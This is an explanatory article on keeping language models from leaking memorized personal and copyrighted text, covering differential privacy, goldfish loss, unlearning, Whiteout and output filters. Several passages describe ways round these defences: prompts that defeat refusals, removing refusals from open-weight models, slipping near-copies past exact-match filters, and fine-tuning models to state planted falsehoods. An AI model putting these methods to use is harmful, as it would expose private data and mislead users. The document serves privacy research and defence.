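For a batch of B sequences with changes g₁ to g_B, the update is:

update = [clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_B) + noise] / B

In VaultGemma's training, a single sequence can shift a batch's total update by no more than C. That shift is spread over a billion weights, each of which receives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.61 × C, so the noise hides the sequence's effect. The model can still learn a rule of grammar because thousands of sequences push the weights the same way. If 1% of a batch of about 518,000 sequences does so, the combined push can be as large as 5,180 × C.

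This is why private training needs huge batches. Each VaultGemma update used about 530 million tokens, roughly 30 times as many as the largest batches used to train the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a far bigger model.

Some developers apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a model. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can give a false sense of security, because it doesn't protect text the model memorized before fine-tuning.

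### What VaultGemma lost

VaultGemma is much less capable than Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. Its scores are closer to those of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Common sense | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

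Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's older training data and design. The largest loss is in trivia, as we would expect from a method that suppresses rare details.

Private training can also lead a model to invent more. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. A Gemma 2 model trained on the same data as VaultGemma reached 50.3%, though it has twice as many parameters. GPT-2, which is older than the Wikipedia articles, did about as well as VaultGemma.

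They also fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly newer than its original training data. After ordinary fine-tuning, 37.7% of its claims about those topics were supported. After fine-tuning with differential privacy at an ε of 8, 31.6% were supported, no better than the 32.9% before fine-tuning.

Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads the probability of the next token over more candidates. A model can still learn from thousands of examples that a birth date belongs in a certain place in a sentence, even if noise has hidden the date itself. It may then fill the gap with an invented date. Private training could therefore leave a model's answers with fewer true personal details and more false ones.

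### Text that appears in many sequences

VaultGemma reproduced none of its training text in Google's main test. The researchers ran the usual extraction test, with 50-token prefixes and suffixes, on about a million samples from the training data. They found no exact matches and none within a 10% difference, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some text. (Google's lawyers may have had a hand in the footnote, which denies any implication that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy.)

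But the guarantee covers a sequence, not a fact. As Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, the model essentially doesn't know a fact that was in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that was in many. Each additional sequence multiplies the limit by another 7.4 or so. For the ten-digit phone number, it rises quickly:

| Sequences that contain the number | Highest probability the guarantee allows |
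|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 160 million |
| 7 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 12 | No limit |

These are upper limits, and the model may well do much better. But a number that appears on only one web page can still be in seven sequences, because Google used some documents up to seven times in the training data and the guarantee treats each repeat as a separate example.

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) tested the text that the guarantee protects least, using 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile. With one attempt per passage, VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 and 10.7% for a Llama model of about VaultGemma's size. With five attempts, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

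Google's result and this one are compatible. A random sample of training text consists mostly of passages with few copies, which models rarely memorize. These passages came from a benchmark of text that an earlier model could reproduce, so the 7.6% isn't an estimate for web text in general. Some of the passages may also have been predictable without memorization, which the test couldn't rule out because it had no unseen text for comparison. But at least one success is hard to explain by prediction. VaultGemma produced the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string with no pattern to follow, when given the first half.

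Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 prompts that asked for contact details and used common first names. Two answers contained details of real people, one of them an employee of a British local council. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove memorization. Many councils form their email addresses from employees' names, so a model could guess one.

The training setup determines how often a fact must appear before a differentially private model learns it. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes over made-up facts. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an ε of 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at 13 or below the model learned none, even with 60 appearances. VaultGemma has a much stricter ε and still answers some trivia questions, probably because its large batches dilute the noise. The thresholds from the small experiment therefore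 can't show how many copies of a phone number would be safe in a large model's training data.

### Skipping tokens during training

A cheaper method is to leave some tokens out of the loss, so that the model never learns to predict them. This is called the goldfish loss, and the Apertus developers used it for all 15 trillion tokens of their main training run. For a text of n tokens:

L = −(1/m) × [G₁ log P(x₁) + G₂ log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + Gₙ log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

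Each G is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and m is the number of tokens not skipped. Apertus skips about 2% of tokens. The model still receives skipped tokens as context for later tokens.

The software must skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage, or the model would eventually learn them all. It therefore decides whether to skip each token by a fixed calculation on the 50 tokens before it. When someone tries to extract the passage, the model has to predict each skipped token without having learned it. A 500-token passage has about ten such gaps. If the model predicted each one correctly half the time, it would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts.

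To test this, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times each. They gave the finished models up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original, using a score that counts matching words even when there are gaps between them. The average score was about 0.18 out of 1, the same as for passages the models had never trained on. The team also found no notable loss of ability in the models.

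Other factors may explain part of this result. The planted passages were a tiny share of the data, and the last 3 trillion tokens of training contained none of them, so this later training could have weakened any memorization. Training a model of the same size on the same text without the goldfish loss would show how much the method contributed, but it would be very expensive.

The method fails on near-copies for the same reason that deduplication does. An extra line break changes the 50 preceding tokens, so the software skips different tokens in each version, and the model can learn every word from one version or another. The models reproduced 22 of 10,672 planted passages nearly in full. All 22 came from famous texts, such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution, which appear on the web in many layouts. A popular novel could leak in the same way.

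The goldfish loss can fail to protect a short secret even when the training data contains no near-copies of it. If a phone number takes ten tokens and the software skips each with a probability of 2%, the chance that it skips none of them is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The method therefore protects books and articles much better than personal data.

### Refusals

Once a model has memorized something, the simplest remedy is to train it to refuse to reveal it. Most chatbots will not give a private person's home address, for example. This takes little effort and works well against casual requests, but any address the model has memorized stays in its weights. Ha and colleagues point out that an attacker can look for a prompt that gets around the refusal, and researchers have repeatedly found such prompts.

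Refusals are even weaker in open-weight models, because anyone can remove them with further training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say this is why they cleaned the data before training instead of relying on the finished model to refuse.

### Why unlearned text returns

Developers use unlearning to try to make a model behave as if it had never trained on a certain text. Training a new model without the text would achieve this but is very expensive, so most methods fine-tune the existing model. The most direct method is gradient ascent, which changes the weights to make the text less probable, the reverse of ordinary training.

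Text that a model has supposedly unlearned often comes back. According to Ha and colleagues, earlier studies recovered such text by rephrasing the question, by training the model on a little related text, and even by quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory. The usual explanation is that unlearning stops particular prompts from producing the text but leaves most of the stored information in the weights. A different prompt can then still produce the text, and a small change to the weights can make the original prompt work again.

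Unlearning a text more aggressively causes other damage. The text's probability can always fall further, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. The weights that store the text also help with other tasks, so the model gets worse at those too. In one test by Ha and colleagues, a model that had unlearned some birthdays by a related method responded with "October01November01October01" and so on.

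Researchers have therefore looked for more precise changes, such as replacing a memorized detail with another. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) start from a prompt that makes a model output a memorized email address. They estimate how much each layer contributes to the address, then change the layers' weights so that the model outputs a dummy such as "mail@domain.com" instead. They tested the method on three models with between 1.3 billion and 6 billion parameters, and in some settings it stopped every extraction. However, the developer first has to find the memorized details, which is easiest with access to the training data, and an attacker may know of some that the developer missed.

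### Whiteout

Whiteout, which Ha and colleagues presented in 2026, also replaces the stored detail, but with a believable false one. It is for people who discover that a model gives out their birthday, email address or home address. After someone has verified the request, the developer takes three steps:

1. Choose a false detail. For a home address, the software combines a common street name and house number with a real city and checks that the address doesn't exist. For an email address, it uses an invalid domain. For a birthday, it picks another date.
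2. Have the model write about ten sentences that state the false detail in different ways, such as "X was born on" followed by the date.
3. Fine-tune the model on those sentences in the ordinary way.

Training a model to give a false birthday also makes the true one less probable, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 100%. Eventually the true date is no more likely than the remaining wrong dates. Unlike gradient ascent, this training has a natural stopping point, because the false answer's probability can't go above 100%.

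The researchers tested Whiteout on six open-weight models with between 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, and on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Before protection, the open-weight models gave the chosen details in most answers. Afterward, none of the seven models gave a true detail, whether the question was direct or indirect, such as one about "the CEO of Tesla" instead of Elon Musk. Ten sentences per detail were enough even after the researchers had trained a model on 1,000 examples of the true detail. After training on 10,000 examples, it took 100 sentences.

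They compared Whiteout with gradient ascent, a gentler variant called negative preference optimization, and training the model to refuse. All four stopped every leak in the test, but the effects on Llama 3.2 were very different:

| Method | Everyday physical reasoning | Easy science questions |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71% | 79% |
| Whiteout | 71% | 78% |
| Gradient ascent | 32% | 75% |
| Negative preference optimization | 53% | 29% |
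| Training to refuse | 2% | 66% |

The physical reasoning questions have two options, so a score of 2% means the model didn't answer most of them. Ha and colleagues suggest that it had learned to reject prompts in general.

The comparison somewhat favors Whiteout. Developers who use unlearning normally limit the damage by also training on text that the model should keep, but the researchers left this step out of every method. They also chose settings that stopped all the leaks, however much that damaged the model. The table is therefore good evidence that Whiteout does little harm, but weaker evidence that the other methods have to do as much harm as they did in this test.

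Whiteout also resisted attacks that defeat unlearning. The true details did not return when the researchers quantized the models, searched automatically for prompts that would release them, or retrained a model on four of five protected details to see whether the fifth would come back. The models kept nearly all their general ability even with 500 people protected at once.

Each of these attack tests used 100 queries per detail. If a model still gave the true detail 1% of the time, 100 queries would miss it in 37% of cases (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a determined attacker can send far more. A membership test gives some further reassurance, because after Whiteout it no longer distinguished the true detail from random ones. Ranking the true birthday among all possible dates by probability, as in the exposure test for planted secrets, would be a stronger check.

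The details were also easier to control than those in a real request. The main tests covered 50 people, 29 of them invented. When a model had no consistent email or home address for a real person, the researchers taught it a made-up one. GPT-4o-mini refuses to give private addresses, so they protected four famous people's birthdays and the addresses of two public buildings instead. They also assumed that the true detail was no longer online and that the attacker knew nothing about the person's connections to others. An attacker who knows who a judge's neighbour is could still ask for the neighbour's address.

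If further tests confirm the results, cost won't be an obstacle, since protecting and testing one detail on GPT-4o-mini cost about $0.14. But the owner of an open-weight model can't protect the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Replacing a leak with a falsehood

Whiteout works by making the model confidently give a wrong answer that it memorized from text the developer wrote. The user can't tell this from an ordinary hallucination. More than 80% of the protected models' answers matched the false detail exactly, so asking again usually gives the same answer, which makes it look reliable.

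Giving a false address seems a good trade for a judge whose real address could attract a gunman. A refusal suggests that there is something to find, while a false address where nobody lives wastes the attacker's time. The trade looks worse for less dangerous details, such as a date of birth. A colleague who wants to send a card on the right day, or a journalist checking the date, gets an answer that the company knows is false.

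The false detail may also break the European rule that personal data must be accurate, which the privacy group noyb cited in its complaints about ChatGPT. The person protected by Whiteout has asked for the change, so they probably wouldn't complain, but it is an open question whether their consent satisfies the rule.

A developer could avoid most of the deception by adding a filter that recognises the false address and replaces the whole answer with a refusal. The filter would need to list only the false details, so anyone who stole the list would not learn any true addresses. If someone bypassed the filter, the model would still give the false address. Ha and colleagues don't test this combination. It would be harder to use with birthdays, because a false birthday for one person is the true birthday of many others.

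The same method can make a model misstate facts that nobody has a right to change. Using five sentences for each fact, the researchers changed the location of the White House to Salt Lake City, the British prime minister's home to Chester, and the start of the First World War to 1873. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected some such attempts, including one to change the White House address, but accepted a false birthday for Abraham Lincoln. The researchers call for checks on who requests a change and what it would affect. Nobody can impose these checks on someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home.

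### Matching answers against known text

A developer's last chance to stop a leak from the weights is to check the model's answer before the user receives it. The developer can keep an index of protected text and block any answer that matches it. Code assistants can check their suggestions against public code in the same way. The book experiments showed that Google's Gemini has this kind of filter.

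To save space, the index can be a Bloom filter, a compact table that occasionally reports a match by mistake but never misses an exact one. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization, describes a proposal to check each short string of the model's output against such a table. When a string matches, the model generates different tokens until there is no match.

Exact matching is easy to defeat, even by accident. Suppose a filter blocks any answer that shares 50 consecutive tokens with a protected article. If a model reproduces a 99-token paragraph but changes the 50th token from "big" to "large", the longest matching run is 49 tokens, so the filter lets the copy through even though 98 of the 99 tokens are the same. Changing every 50th token would get a 1,000-token article past the filter with 20 changes.

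Generating new tokens after each match could still produce a near-verbatim copy. The model could reproduce 49 tokens, switch to another word when the filter blocks the next one, and then return to the original, as Llama did after writing "Mom" for "Mum" in *Harry Potter*. Blocking the whole answer is safer, but it also prevents the model from helping a user who has quoted a paragraph from an article and has a question about it.

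Lowering the limit to ten tokens would catch the altered paragraph, but it would also block many ordinary sentences. A better filter would count the differences between the answer and the closest protected passage, and block anything within, say, five edits per 50 tokens. This would take more computation than looking up exact strings and would still miss a translation or a close paraphrase.

A filter that blocks only long matches can't protect a phone number, because the number is too short. A developer could block everything that looks like a phone number, but that would also stop the chatbot from giving the number of a restaurant.

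### Blocking names

To protect a person, a developer can instead block their name. Suppose a chatbot keeps generating the false claim that a teacher has a criminal record. The model may have made up the claim, so there may be no document to remove from the training data. A filter that blocks every answer containing the teacher's name works whether the claim was made up or came from the training data.

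The filter also stops every true statement about the teacher, and every statement about anyone else with the same name. It can be easy to get around, because a user could ask about "the head of mathematics" at the school and the model could answer without using the name. Whiteout changes the answer itself, so it can cover such indirect questions, but only for a specific detail the developer has chosen to replace.

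### Detecting a leak before the first word

A model processes the prompt before it generates anything, and its internal state at that point may already show whether it is about to recite a stored text. In *ISACL*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to detect this. They gave excerpts from well-known novels to Llama and Mistral models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each excerpt, they averaged the last layer's activations over the prompt and labelled the case by how closely the model's continuation resembled the real one. The classifier learned to predict the label from these averages and from related passages retrieved from an index of protected books.

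The method was right in 91.88% to 95.05% of cases in the main tests. A developer could use it to stop a risky answer before using any computation on it. The developer would still need an index of protected text. The method also requires access to the model's internal state, so a company that only buys the service can't add it.

The accuracy would probably be lower in practice. The researchers kept only the continuations most and least similar to the originals, and those in between are the hardest to judge. Leaks are also very rare in ordinary use. Suppose one answer in 10,000 would contain copied text, and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both kinds of answer. In a million answers, it would catch 95 of the 100 leaks but also flag about 50,000 harmless answers. A developer could reasonably use such a warning to trigger a slower comparison with the protected text, but not to block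 answers without that comparison.
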